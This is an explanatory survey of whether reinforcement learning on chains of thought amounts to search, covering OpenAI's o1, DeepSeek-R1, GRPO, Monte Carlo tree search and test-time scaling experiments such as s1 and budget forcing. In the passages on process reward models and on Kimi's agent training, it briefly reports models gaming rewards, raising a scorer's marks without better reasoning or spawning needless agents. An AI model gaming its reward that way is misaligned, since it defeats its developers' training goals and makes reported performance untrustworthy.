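# Is reinforcement learning on chains of thought a form of search? DeepSeek-R1 and its open replications

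## What "search" means here, and the dispute over OpenAI's o1

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working at length before it answers. The American company OpenAI released the first widely known one, o1, in September 2024. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, followed with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and published its training method, which other research groups then tried to reproduce on open models. Both companies credit their models' reasoning to reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward. The text these models write often reads like the work of a person looking for a solution, who tries one approach, finds a fault in it and moves on to another.

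People have argued over whether o1 uses search ever since it came out. In AI, the word has an old and fairly strict meaning, in which a program stores candidate solutions and chooses which to work on next, as chess programs do. If o1 depended on such a program, anyone hoping to copy it would have to build one, along with the scoring models that guide it. Otherwise, a much simpler method might be enough. Hardly anyone would deny that o1 searches in some looser sense, and much of the disagreement has come from people using different meanings of the word.

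### Chains of thought and rewards

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each based on all the text so far. A base model has learned only to do this, by predicting huge quantities of text. The chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is what a model writes while working on a problem, before its final answer. In OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), a recorded talk, the researcher Giambattista Parascandolo illustrated its effect with an example from 2021. A shop sells 29 bags of potatoes in the morning and 17 in the afternoon, each weighing 7 kilograms. GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, gave the total weight as 46 kilograms, which is the number of bags. When he asked the same model to think about the problem first, it wrote down 203 kilograms for the morning and 119 for the afternoon, and with those intermediate results in its text,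 it got 322.

Prompting of this kind gives little control over how the model works, and reinforcement learning gives more. The model attempts many problems, something scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring text more likely. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), the paper on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR, for training that replaces a trained judge with a function that marks the answer right or wrong by comparing it with the known one.

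Checking only the final answer takes little compute, but if a chain of two hundred steps ends in a wrong answer, the reward doesn't show which step caused the error. A process reward model (PRM) is a separate trained model that scores each intermediate step. A value model estimates how likely a partial solution is to end in success. Their scores can differ because a correct step may not lead to a solution. *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, a lecture by Rush and Ritter on how o1 might work, gives the direct way to measure the chance of success, which is to let the model finish the partial solution N times and take the share of attempts that pass the check. A value model is trained to estimate that share without running N full attempts at every step.

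A developer can use either kind of scorer during training and then discard it, so the scorer's existence doesn't settle whether the released model searches. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, makes the same distinction between training and use for rewards in general. In reinforcement learning, a reward permanently changes the model's weights, while in search at the time of use it guides work on one problem without changing them.

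### One round of tree search

One small puzzle is to make 25 from 2, 3 and 5, using each number once and ordinary arithmetic. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), made famous by game-playing programs such as AlphaGo, would grow a tree of partial results. Suppose it has tried two openings so far. It has tried 2×3, which leaves 6 and 5, twice without success, and 2+3, which leaves 5 and 5, once, ending in 5+5=10. The next round has four steps.

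1. Select. For each opening the program computes w/n + α√(ln N / n). Here n is the number of visits to that opening, w the number of those visits that ended in success, N the number of visits to the position above it, and α a constant that sets how much the program favours neglected branches. With α at 1, the opening 2×3 scores about 0.74 and 2+3 about 1.05. The program goes to 2+3, simply because it has tried it less.
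2. Expand. The language model proposes ways to go on from 5 and 5, and the program adds one of them to the tree, say 5×5.
3. Evaluate. Normally the model would now write on to a final answer, or a value model would score the position. Here the sum is already complete, and a checker returns 1 for success.
4. Back up. The program adds the result to every position on the path. The opening 2+3 now has two visits and one success, so its score rises to about 1.33, against 0.83 for 2×3, and a further round would return to it.

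On a mathematics problem, the moves are sentences or steps of reasoning, and there may be thousands of rounds. Beam search is a simpler, related method. *Investigating Inference-time Scaling for Chain of Multi-modal Thought* (2025) describes a program that keeps a fixed number of chains, extends each in several ways, scores them all with a verifier and prunes back to the original number. Both methods are explicit search because a program outside the model holds the candidates and allocates effort among them. Developers can also use such programs to generate training text. In *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025) explore MCTS as a source of synthetic examples of reasoning.

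### Where the searching might happen

The model can also try the puzzle twice from scratch, without the outside program. In one attempt, it multiplies all the numbers, gets 30 and stops. In the other, it writes (2+3)×5=25. A checker picks the second answer, though with more attempts a majority vote could be used instead. This is parallel sampling. It could be called a very shallow search, but no attempt uses the results of another, and it is more useful as a baseline that more sophisticated methods have to beat.

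A model can also find the answer within a single chain of thought. It tries 2×3×5=30, finds that this is too big, considers adding two of the numbers before multiplying, and arrives at (2+3)×5=25. This is in-context search, in which the model tries, judges and abandons options inside one chain of thought, with no program managing it. MCTS goes back to a clean earlier position and carries over only its counts. A chain can't return to a clean position because the failed attempt stays in the text. That takes up space, but the model can use the details of the failure (30 is too big, so one multiplication should become an addition).

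Xiang and colleagues argue that o1 and DeepSeek-R1 show behaviour consistent with this kind of search. They say ordinary training text fails to teach it because books present the finished argument and leave out the failed attempts. Their example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad. Its solution fits in a few sentences and needs no special knowledge, yet only a handful of the 600 or so contestants found it. Most tried standard tools that don't work on the problem, and published solutions barely mention those failures.

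Training can also be called search. Suppose the model reaches 25 in one attempt out of ten. Reinforcement learning rewards that attempt, the weights shift, and after enough rounds the model may write (2+3)×5 straight away. Training has searched possible answers for ones that earn reward, but the developer ran that search beforehand and the user sees none of it. Every successful use of reinforcement learning is search in this sense, so calling it search is true but not very informative. The more interesting possibility is that this kind of training *produces* in-context search, because chains in which the model catches its own errors earn more reward than chains in which it doesn't.

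Researchers don't agree on what counts as "search." Wei and colleagues class an ordinary chain of thought as decoding along a single path and contrast it with search, while Xiang and colleagues count a single path as search if it contains the right moves. The two groups could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether to call what it does search.

### What would count as in-context search

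The word "Wait" in a trace is weak evidence. A model can pick up the phrase as a habit of style, and write it when it is about to repeat the answer it already had. To call a chain a search one would want to see most of the following:

- Branching. The chain takes up at least two different options, as opposed to one option in two wordings.
- Evaluation. It judges the options, and the judgements have something to do with which ones are any good.
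- Return. After rejecting an option it resumes from an earlier point in the problem. In the puzzle, that means going back to 2, 3 and 5 and not trying to repair 30.
- Dependence. The final choice depends on what came up along the way. One can test this by cutting the failed attempt out of the trace, or swapping in a different one, and checking whether the continuation changes.
- Advantage. One long chain does better than parallel sampling that uses the same number of tokens.

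Dependence is by no me​ans easy to establish by reading alone, and it carries a lot of the weight.

Readers can see branching and return in the text of a chain, but it takes an experiment to tell whether a failed attempt shaped a later one. A chain can be a search without having an advantage over independent guesses, because a search can be ineffective. But if a long chain does no better than independent guesses made with the same compute, "several attempts laid end to end" describes it just as well.

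### o1 and the guesses about it

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, published on 12 September 2024, reports that o1 was trained by large-scale reinforcement learning on its chain of thought and learned, among other things, to "try a different approach when the current one isn't working". Two plots show accuracy on AIME, a US mathematics competition with 15 questions per paper, rising with the compute used in training and at the time of use. On the 2024 papers, o1 averaged 74% with one sample per problem and no selection program, 83% with a vote among 64 samples, and 93% when a learned scoring function re-ranked 1,000 samples. OpenAI labelled the results that relied on selection. It also hid the raw chains from users, which left outsiders only a few published examples to study.

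Nathan Lambert, who works on language-model training at the Allen Institute for AI, published his first interpretation of o1 that month in Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1*. He inferred that OpenAI had trained o1 with step-level rewards and that, in use, o1 generated several candidates for each reasoning step and rated them before continuing. Such a procedure is explicit search, but only one step deep. He thought a single model might serve as both the generator and the process reward model.

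Lambert's evidence was indirect. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1-preview, and since he doubted that the model was larger than GPT-4o, he supposed that the price covered hidden parallel computation. The plot of accuracy against test-time compute also seemed to require a setting that OpenAI could adjust, such as the number of candidates. Finally, the published traces showed the model backtracking and checking its work, which he thought would be odd for a model that only predicts the next token, because such models tended to stick with their errors. The price was the weakest evidence, since a company can charge what it likes. Lambert labeled the candidate scheme a guess. He also reported that an OpenAI representative, answering developers' questions, had called o1 a "model" and "not a system", and he warned that this description might be incomplete.

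At least one OpenAI researcher had shared his doubt about next-token prediction. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Lightman recalled that he had not expected such a model to backtrack until he read traces in which it did. Brown added that backtracking and self-correction had appeared "almost emergently" once the team let the model think for longer. He described MCTS as a form of reasoning that suited Go but failed in poker, and praised o1's method for being general. In the October talk, their colleague Ahmed El-Kishky described the model's thinking as "exploring within the context itself". These are descriptions of in-context search by people who had seen the traces, but they are not a full account of the training, and the speakers were open about how much they had to leave out.

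Sasha Rush and Daniel Ritter sorted the possible explanations of o1 into four "suspects". They assumed that the finished system was one model writing one coherent chain, so their hypotheses mostly concern how OpenAI trained it.

| Hypothesis | Training procedure | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | Sample many chains, keep those with correct answers, train on them | Simple, scalable, with good earlier results | No evidence that it teaches correction or planning; inefficient as search |
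| Process rewards | Guide the sampling with step scores, then train on chains that succeed | Intermediate guidance works | Perhaps too little for planning; generator and guide must merge into one chain |
| Search, as in AlphaZero | Run guided search, label the outcomes, retrain both model and guide | A major proven success in games; can absorb more training compute | Costly, complex, and at odds with OpenAI's comments |
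| Learning to correct | Start from failed chains, search for corrections, train on the whole text | Teaches correction and planning; one model at use | Complex training; limited evidence |

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself with tree search. The last two rows show that the senses of "search" can combine. A developer could run a tree search during training, write out the branches it explored as one stream of text, and train a model to produce such streams. The released model would then search in context without running a separate tree search.

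In December Lambert argued the reverse of his September view, in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024). He set out to show that one could build o1 with outcome rewards and one long chain, without a tree in training or use. The main obstacle was the plot of accuracy against test-time compute, which he had earlier read as a sign that the compute could be controlled. His new explanation, which he credited to Hamish Ivison and Dylan Patel, needs only ordinary samples. The model answers each question many times, and each chain stops on its own, some after a short length and others after a long one. Sorting the chains into bins by length and plotting the accuracy of each bin produces a graph of accuracy against test-time compute, even though nobody controlled the compute.

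Lambert's argument requires enough samples from each question in each bin, a condition he partly spelled out. Otherwise, the long bins fill up with hard questions and the comparison is unfair. The curve also rises only if longer chains are right more often, and he had no o1 data to show that they are. He showed that the plot was compatible with a single chain, which removes a piece of evidence for tree search but isn't evidence against it.

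He did have first-hand evidence for the claim that outcome rewards can produce o1's style. His team had continued the RLVR training of Tülu 3 well past the point of general usefulness, and the model began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that" several times in one chain, though nobody had rewarded it for checking. But he gave no counts and did not test whether the checks caught any errors, so this is evidence about the wording of traces more than about search.

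Lambert's December account was also more qualified than its headline. He supposed that OpenAI used other language models to find where a failed chain went wrong and to write a better continuation, and he granted that this is close in spirit to process rewards. He also conceded that reinforcement learning is itself "a version of search", in that it explores to maximise reward, but he denied that o1 used tree search.

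The dispute resumed on 20 December, when OpenAI previewed o1's successor, o3. François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzle benchmark, wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that o3 seemed to search over possible chains of thought, guided by an evaluator model, perhaps somewhat as AlphaZero does. He called this speculation. Search was an attractive explanation for o3's high cost, which reached thousands of dollars per puzzle in the most expensive setting. Lambert's reply, in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), explained the cost without search. ARC Prize had reported 5.7 billion tokens for 100 puzzles with 1,024 samples each, or about 55,000 tokens per sample, which is a plausible length for a single chain. Generating many samples and voting among them would account for the rest of the cost. OpenAI's Nat McAleese, quoted in *o3 oh my*, also wrote on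 20 December that o1 was "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning.

That statement fits everything else OpenAI's staff had said about o1 in use, and it makes a hidden tree search at that stage unlikely. It doesn't cover how OpenAI rewarded the chains during training, or whether a search program had produced some of the training text. Lambert was still inferring the answers to both questions, and nobody outside OpenAI could check them because the company kept the raw chains and the training recipe secret.

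## What DeepSeek and other developers reported

Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek published its training method. It described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1 that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek started from its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and skipped supervised fine-tuning, the usual stage in which a model imitates example answers, because it suspected that human examples would limit what the model tried.

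### How R1-Zero learned

The revised version of the company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions at each training step. A program then checked the answers by fixed rules, comparing a mathematical result with the known one or running code against test cases. The program also gave credit for putting the reasoning and the final answer between the right markers, but no part of the reward scored the reasoning itself.

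An algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) turned these rewards into changes to the model. For each answer it computes an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are correct and that all 16 follow the format, so the format reward cancels out. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes the text of the 4 correct answers more likely and the text of the other 12 less likely. GRPO also limits how much a single update can gain by changing the model's probabilities. It penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps.

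This formula gives rare successes more weight. If only 1 answer in 16 is correct, its advantage is about +3.87. But if all 16 are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question, so training can reinforce only answers that the model samples.

GRPO applies the same advantage to every token of an answer. *A Brief Overview* (2026), a review of related training methods, counts this as a weakness because the algorithm doesn't identify which step earned the reward. But it helps in-context search, because GRPO doesn't penalize exploration that ends in the right answer. A chain that takes a wrong turn, corrects it and reaches the right answer gets +1.73 on every token, including those in the wrong turn. GRPO doesn't penalize pointless exploration in such a chain either, which is one reason to be careful about interpreting long chains as searches.

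The older algorithm PPO would have needed a value model as well. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of the paper, DeepSeek argues that a value model's estimates are especially hard to get right for long chains. The model being trained may later revise or contradict what it has written, so a partial chain is a poor guide to the result. If so, this is also a problem for tree search, which usually relies on such estimates to choose a branch. An outside program also gains less from pruning bad starts as the model gets better at recovering from them within a chain.

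### What came out of the training

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million answers in total. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one attempt per question. A majority vote among 16 answers raised it to 86.7%.

The chains also grew steadily longer. DeepSeek attributes this growth to "intrinsic adaptation" alone, but a higher length limit also contributed. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. Presumably the old limit had been cutting off some chains that would have reached a correct answer. The jump is decent evidence that the model could use extra text, but it doesn't show whether the model used it to try alternatives or to work through one approach more carefully.

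DeepSeek's best-known example is what it calls an "aha moment", in which an intermediate version of the model works on an equation with nested square roots. The model squares both sides twice, arrives at a fourth-degree equation, breaks off with "Wait, wait", and goes back to the original equation. Returning to an earlier point is one sign of search, but in the abridged trace that DeepSeek printed, the second attempt also starts by squaring both sides, so it doesn't show the model trying a different option. DeepSeek also reports that the model's use of the word "wait" rose suddenly during training, but this measures only a change in vocabulary.

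The base model may have seen this kind of reasoning before. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add synthetic data, but the web pages it trained on included many answers written by OpenAI's models. To rule out copying from o1, DeepSeek ran the same kind of training on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, a month before o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned version. So the gain in accuracy doesn't depend on exposure to o1's traces. The experiment doesn't show whether base models already reflect on their work before such training, but outside groups could test that.

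R1 itself is less clean as an experiment. R1-Zero's chains were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples written in a conversational style of thinking.
2. It ran reinforcement learning as before, with an added reward for keeping to one language.
3. It fine-tuned again on about 800,000 samples, roughly three quarters of them reasoning problems.
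4. It ran a second round of reinforcement learning, in which trained reward models judged helpfulness and safety on general requests.

R1's AIME accuracy fell to 59.0% after the first stage, recovered to 74.0% after the second and finished at 79.8%, barely above R1-Zero. The extra training mainly improved readability and general usefulness. R1 also learned some of its habits of reflection by imitation, so R1-Zero is better evidence that rewarding correct answers can produce those habits.

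### The methods DeepSeek gave up

DeepSeek had also tried the more elaborate methods that many people expected to find inside o1, including process reward models, which score individual reasoning steps. Its objections to these models were practical. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and hard to judge whether one is correct, because automatic labelling may be unreliable and human labelling doesn't scale. A trained scorer also invites reward hacking, in which the model learns to raise its score without reasoning any better, and retraining the scorer to prevent this takes more compute. DeepSeek found process reward models good at ranking finished answers and useful for guiding a search, but judged that in large-scale training the benefit didn't justify the extra compute.

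DeepSeek's experiment with Monte Carlo tree search was modeled on AlphaZero and closely resembles the third of Rush and Ritter's hypotheses about o1. DeepSeek prompted the model to mark off its reasoning steps with tags, so that a program could treat each step as a move. The program then searched for answers to a set of questions, guided by a value model trained beforehand. DeepSeek trained both the reasoning model and the value model on the results and repeated the cycle, hoping that the improved models would search better and so produce better training data.

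DeepSeek ran into two problems when it scaled up the search. The first was the number of options. A chess position allows a few dozen legal moves, but the number of possible continuations of a text grows exponentially with their length. DeepSeek capped how far the program could extend each node, and the model then tended to get stuck in local optima, where the options within reach all look worse than the current one. The second problem was the value model, which guides every step of the search, so its errors damage everything the search produces. DeepSeek could not train a value model fine-grained enough to keep improving, and AlphaGo's training cycle had depended on that improvement.

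DeepSeek says these failures don't imply that the methods are incapable of producing good reasoning models. It also says MCTS can improve results at inference time when paired with a value model trained in advance, but it could not get search to repeatedly improve the model itself.

DeepSeek still suggests complementing R1 with explicit search, such as voting or MCTS, because R1's chains sometimes get stuck in a wrong line of reasoning. Voting raised R1's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 79.8% to 86.7%. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this kind of training, a vote among 64 answers raised accuracy only from 9.3% to 13.4%. DeepSeek explains the gap by noting that independent samples can't build on one another. That may be right, but R1 and GPT-4o differ in many other ways. A fair test would compare long chains with repeated samples from the same model.

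Comparing its work with MCTS and beam search, DeepSeek writes that its training rewards "in-context search abilities". It therefore describes what happens inside R1's chains as search, while reporting that it abandoned tree search in training. However, DeepSeek uses the phrase only in passing and did not measure how well it fits the chains.

### Kimi k1.5, QwQ-32B and Lambert's reading

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released its reasoning model Kimi k1.5 on the same day as R1. Moonshot also reported using no Monte Carlo tree search, value model or process reward model, and credited its results to long chains of thought and a better training algorithm. Because the reports came out together, neither company could have copied the other's, so their agreement is stronger evidence that this simple method works than a later replication would be. Moonshot's report is weaker evidence about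 tree search than DeepSeek's, because DeepSeek tried tree search and Moonshot chose to leave it out.

Alibaba's Qwen team followed with QwQ-32B in March 2025. The team says it used reinforcement learning with outcome rewards, checking mathematics answers automatically and running the model's code on a server. The model got no partial credit for intermediate steps, according to *Compact Reasoning*, a news summary of the release. A later stage added a general reward model, which Alibaba Cloud says improved instruction-following and agent performance.

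Qwen, however, started QwQ-32B's training from a "cold-start checkpoint", a model already prepared for this kind of training, rather than from a bare base model, and did not disclose the data. One of DeepSeek's experiments suggests that such preparation could matter a lot. DeepSeek gave Qwen2.5-32B, the base model for QwQ-32B, more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and got 47.0% on AIME 2024. When it fine-tuned a model of the same family and size on R1's outputs, with no reinforcement learning, it got 72.6%. A model can evidently learn to produce long, effective chains by imitating a stronger one. QwQ-32B is therefore good evidence that developers can do without step rewards, but it is much weaker evidence about where its style of reasoning came from.

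Lambert had at first suspected that o1 used search but later argued against the idea, and he took R1 as support for his later view. In Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025), published the day after R1's release, he wrote that attempts to replicate o1 pointed strongly away from explicit search, especially at inference time. He concluded that o1 "really was, and is, a language model" whose new behaviour came from a lot of reinforcement learning, and he promised to comment later on the "demise" of process reward models and MCTS.

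"Demise" was a little premature, at least for tree search in training. R1 scored about the same as o1 on AIME 2024 (79.8% against 79.2%, by DeepSeek's figures), so a developer could reach that level without tree search. That doesn't establish that OpenAI did the same, but it removed the main reason for thinking OpenAI had used tree search, which was that nobody could see how a plain language model would reach that level without it.

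### Tree search put back into training

Later that year, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) built MCTS into RLVR training in *DeepSearch* and got an improvement. They objected that the ordinary method has nothing to reinforce when a handful of independent samples all miss the solution, which follows from the GRPO formula. They wanted to find successes on hard problems more systematically.

DeepSearch keeps only the problems that the model mostly fails. For each one, a program grows a tree of reasoning steps, each up to 256 tokens long, and adds eight continuations at each expansion. It picks the most promising unexpanded node in the whole tree, whereas ordinary Monte Carlo tree search starts again at the root and works down. An automatic checker marks the finished answers, and the program passes each result back along the path, giving more weight to later steps. If the program finds no correct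 answer, it trains the model against the wrong answer that the model wrote with the most confidence. It also stores correct solutions to hard problems for reuse.

The design avoids much of what made DeepSeek's attempts fail. It takes its values from checked answers, so it needs no trained value model. It can also give different steps in a chain different amounts of credit without a process reward model. All of this happens during training. The finished model writes ordinary single chains, and Wu and colleagues tested it that way.

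The starting model had 1.5 billion parameters and had been trained on R1's outputs, then for 3,000 steps with ordinary RLVR. The scores below are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Further training | Extra steps | GPU hours | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 61.70% |
| Plain RLVR | 325 | 326 | 61.78% |
| Plain RLVR with a penalty on drift | 785 | 789 | 62.08% |
| Plain RLVR with a penalty on drift | 1,875 | 1,883 | 62.02% |
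| DeepSearch | 50 | 330 | 62.95% |

For the same compute, training with tree search gained 1.25 points and plain training gained 0.08. Nearly six times as much plain training still scored lower. These differences are small, and they may not come from tree search alone, because DeepSearch also filters the problems and reuses solutions. The model is very small by current standards and had already had so much plain training that more of it could add little. Wu and colleagues tested DeepSearch only on mathematics.

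The first version used a basic form of MCTS, and its accuracy fell to 60.27%, below the starting point. Changing how the program passed results back through the tree, shared out credit and chose nodes eventually turned the loss into a gain. The basic version alone would have been a negative result much like DeepSeek's.

### Developers' reports in 2026

Judging by their published descriptions, developers of open models have stayed close to the simple recipe. For its V4 models, DeepSeek trained separate experts for different domains with supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, then merged them by training a single model to reproduce their skills. A technical commentary, *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), adds that DeepSeek used a generative reward model, a language model acting as judge, for tasks that are hard to check by rule. This brings back trained judges for those tasks, but judging them is different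 from scoring each step of a proof. Neither description presents tree search as part of the recipe, though both are so brief that they could easily have left it out.

Moonshot has moved further towards parallel work with *Kimi K2.5* (2026), which introduces "Agent Swarm". The model learns to split a task into sub-problems and have several agents work on them at once. This differs from parallel sampling, which makes independent attempts at the same problem, and from MCTS, which uses a fixed formula to decide which branch to extend. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) sets out the reward for the coordinating model: the outcome of the task, plus bonuses for real gains in speed and for sub-agents that finish their work. Moonshot gradually reduces both bonuses to zero during training, leaving only the outcome, so that the model can't earn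 reward by starting agents it doesn't need.

Kimi (2026) announced Kimi K3 in July with maximum "thinking effort" as the default and lower settings to follow. In 2024, Lambert interpreted a control over test-time compute as a hint that o1 ran some kind of search. Such a setting is weak evidence of search, because a developer could implement it with longer chains, more chains or both.

### How far to trust a failed attempt

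DeepSeek got another negative result early in the project, when it tried reinforcement learning on a model with 7 billion parameters and another with 16 billion. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and their answers got longer and more repetitive. DeepSeek advises other researchers to start with large models. But the training did work on Qwen2-Math-7B, the model from DeepSeek's test for copying, which also has 7 billion parameters, so size alone can't have been the obstacle.

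DeepSeek describes no further attempt at tree search. It also didn't publish scores, model sizes or compute budgets for the failed runs, so an outsider can't tell how close MCTS came to working or whether a better value model would have fixed it. The report does support the judgement that a capable team that wanted tree search to work found plain reinforcement learning a better use of its compute at the time. R1-Zero's success is firmer evidence that step scores and tree search aren't necessary for reasoning at roughly o1's level, since one working model is enough to show this. But failed attempts, however many, can't show that tree search is unable to reach that level too.

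## Experiments on open models: longer chains, repeated sampling and what training adds

DeepSeek reported how long R1-Zero's chains grew and how often they ended in a correct answer, but it did little to investigate what the extra text contributed. With open models, outside researchers can test this by cutting chains short or extending them, comparing one long chain with many short ones, and checking what a model could do before reinforcement learning.

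### s1 and budget forcing

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to produce a good reasoning model whose accuracy rises with compute. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write a chain of thought for each. They removed badly formatted questions and any that either of two ordinary Qwen models could solve. From the rest they drew 1,000 questions across 50 fields, favouring those with long chains. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to imitate the 1,000 chains took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. The resulting model, s1, scored 50.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 26.7% for the original model.

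They then controlled the length of s1's chains with a procedure they named budget forcing:

1. The researcher chooses a maximum number of thinking tokens, or a number of times to prolong the chain.
2. If the chain reaches the maximum, a program inserts the marker that ends the thinking stage, followed by "Final Answer:", and the model has to answer with what it has.
3. If the model produces that marker sooner than the researcher wants, the program suppresses it and writes "Wait" instead.
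4. The model carries on from "Wait" with all its earlier text in view. The program repeats step 3 as often as the researcher has chosen.

In the paper's example, the model counts two r's in "raspberry" and tries to stop. After "Wait" it rereads the question, goes through the letters again and finds three. The program doesn't check whether the first answer is wrong, so it would have added "Wait" to a correct one too. It also stores no alternatives, so budget forcing isn't explicit search, and any search that occurs happens in the model's context.

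Budget forcing raised s1's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50.0% to 56.7%, or from 15 to 17 of the test's 30 questions. The gain flattened by the sixth "Wait", and Muennighoff and colleagues warn that suppressing the end marker too often can send the model into repetitive loops.

The s1 paper also compares the model with majority voting. Voting among up to 64 answers from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct did not match s1's performance, but Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is the model before fine-tuning, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the 1,000 chains from the effect of longer thinking. A second comparison applied the different methods to s1 itself. One was REBASE, a tree search in which a reward model scores partial solutions and the better ones get more continuations. It did better than both voting and longer single chains, though it requires running the reward model as well. The longer chains in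 that test were produced by prompting s1 for more steps, so the result provides little evidence about budget forcing.

Like the Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's outputs, s1 learned to produce long chains by imitation, without reinforcement learning. It needed only a thousand examples, which suggests that a model already has most of what it needs after ordinary training. Reinforcement learning may still be necessary, because the examples came from another reasoning model, which had to learn from something too. But the fact that a model backtracks doesn't show that it learned to do so by trial and error.

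### Whether longer chains help

s1's curve of accuracy against thinking time looks a lot like OpenAI's curve for o1. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, took it apart and found that most of it came from cutting chains short. Any model does worse if it has to answer before it has finished, and Wu got the same rising curve from ordinary Qwen models that had never trained on long chains.

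Adding "Wait" did much less. In Wu's runs, s1's accuracy rose at the fourth "Wait" and fell at the fifth, as the model switched back and forth between answers. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 (fine-tuned on R1's outputs) stayed at 77.8% accuracy through two additions of "Wait" and kept its previous answer about 98% of the time. Its second continuation was identical to its first in more than half of cases. These results come from one independent researcher and cover only 30 questions, but they suggest that adding "Wait" does not reliably make a model search.

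Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, pushed smaller R1-distilled models much further. In one test, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average chain grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. They suspect that even the initial gain has little to do with better reasoning, and illustrate this with a toy model in which answers lie along a line:

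expected reward = 1/√(2π(s² + r²)) × exp(−d² / (2(s² + r²)))

Here s is the spread of the model's answers, r the width of the region that earns reward, and d the distance between the model's typical answer and the right one. If d is large, a wider spread helps at first because more answers land near the target. The benefit peaks where s² + r² equals d², and beyond that the answers are too scattered. Ghosal and colleagues propose that "Wait" simply increases s, and they found that one model's answers became more varied as they prolonged its chains. However, answers to mathematics problems don't lie on a line where a near miss earns partial credit. The toy model shows that reward can rise and then fall without any search, but it doesn't establish whether that happened here.

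A better way to test long chains than forcing a model past its natural stopping point is to let it stop on its own and vary only the token limit. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, did this with Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that already writes long chains. They also trained it further with GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used, under a cap of 8k tokens per answer. The table gives accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams.

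| Token limit at test | Before the capped training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| 4k | 0.3% | 22.7% |
| 8k | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| 16k | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| 32k | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| 64k | 78.8% | 56.5% |

The rise in the middle column could be Wu's effect, since at 4k every chain hit the limit before reaching an answer. So Zavidnyi and colleagues made the model answer at the cutoff. This raised its 4k score by only about 9 points, leaving it some 70 points below its 64k score. The later text therefore helps this model reach correct answers, though it could be one long derivation rather than a search through alternatives.

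The right-hand column is more surprising. After training, the model hardly used the extra room under the 64k limit, and its answers averaged about 6,000 tokens, down from 27,000. This is probably because a chain that would have succeeded at 20,000 tokens received no reward under the 8k cap, so training made such chains rarer. Adding "Wait" didn't restore the lost accuracy. It made a version trained with a 4k cap write over 2,500 more tokens, but the AIME score stayed the same. All 18 mathematics training runs, on three small models, showed the same reversal.

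So reinforcement learning favours whatever chain length earns reward within the limit, rather than long chains as such. R1-Zero's chains could keep growing because DeepSeek's limit was much higher. In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a 36-billion-parameter model on competitive programming with a limit of 90,000 tokens, and accuracy rose with the logarithm of the average chain length. This is only a correlation, because the later versions of the model had also had more training.

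One of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons bears more directly on search. Before the main training, they taught the model to judge whether a given program was correct, rewarding only the verdict. It then reached about 38% at an average length of roughly 70,000 tokens, whereas the model without this preparation had levelled off at about 33%. They think the model had become better at judging its own attempts as it wrote. If so, the quality of evaluation matters as well as the length of the chain, as one would expect of a search. But the extra stage also gave the model more training, which might explain some of the gain, and they didn't examine the chains to see whether its judgment had improved.

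### One long chain or many short ones

Results conflict on whether one long chain beats several independent attempts that use the same number of tokens. Ghosal and colleagues split 16,000 tokens among several chains and took a vote, which gave up to 22% higher accuracy than extending one chain. *L1* (2025), a paper on training models to control the length of their reasoning, reports that parallel sampling was "almost always worse" than longer chains that used the same number of tokens.

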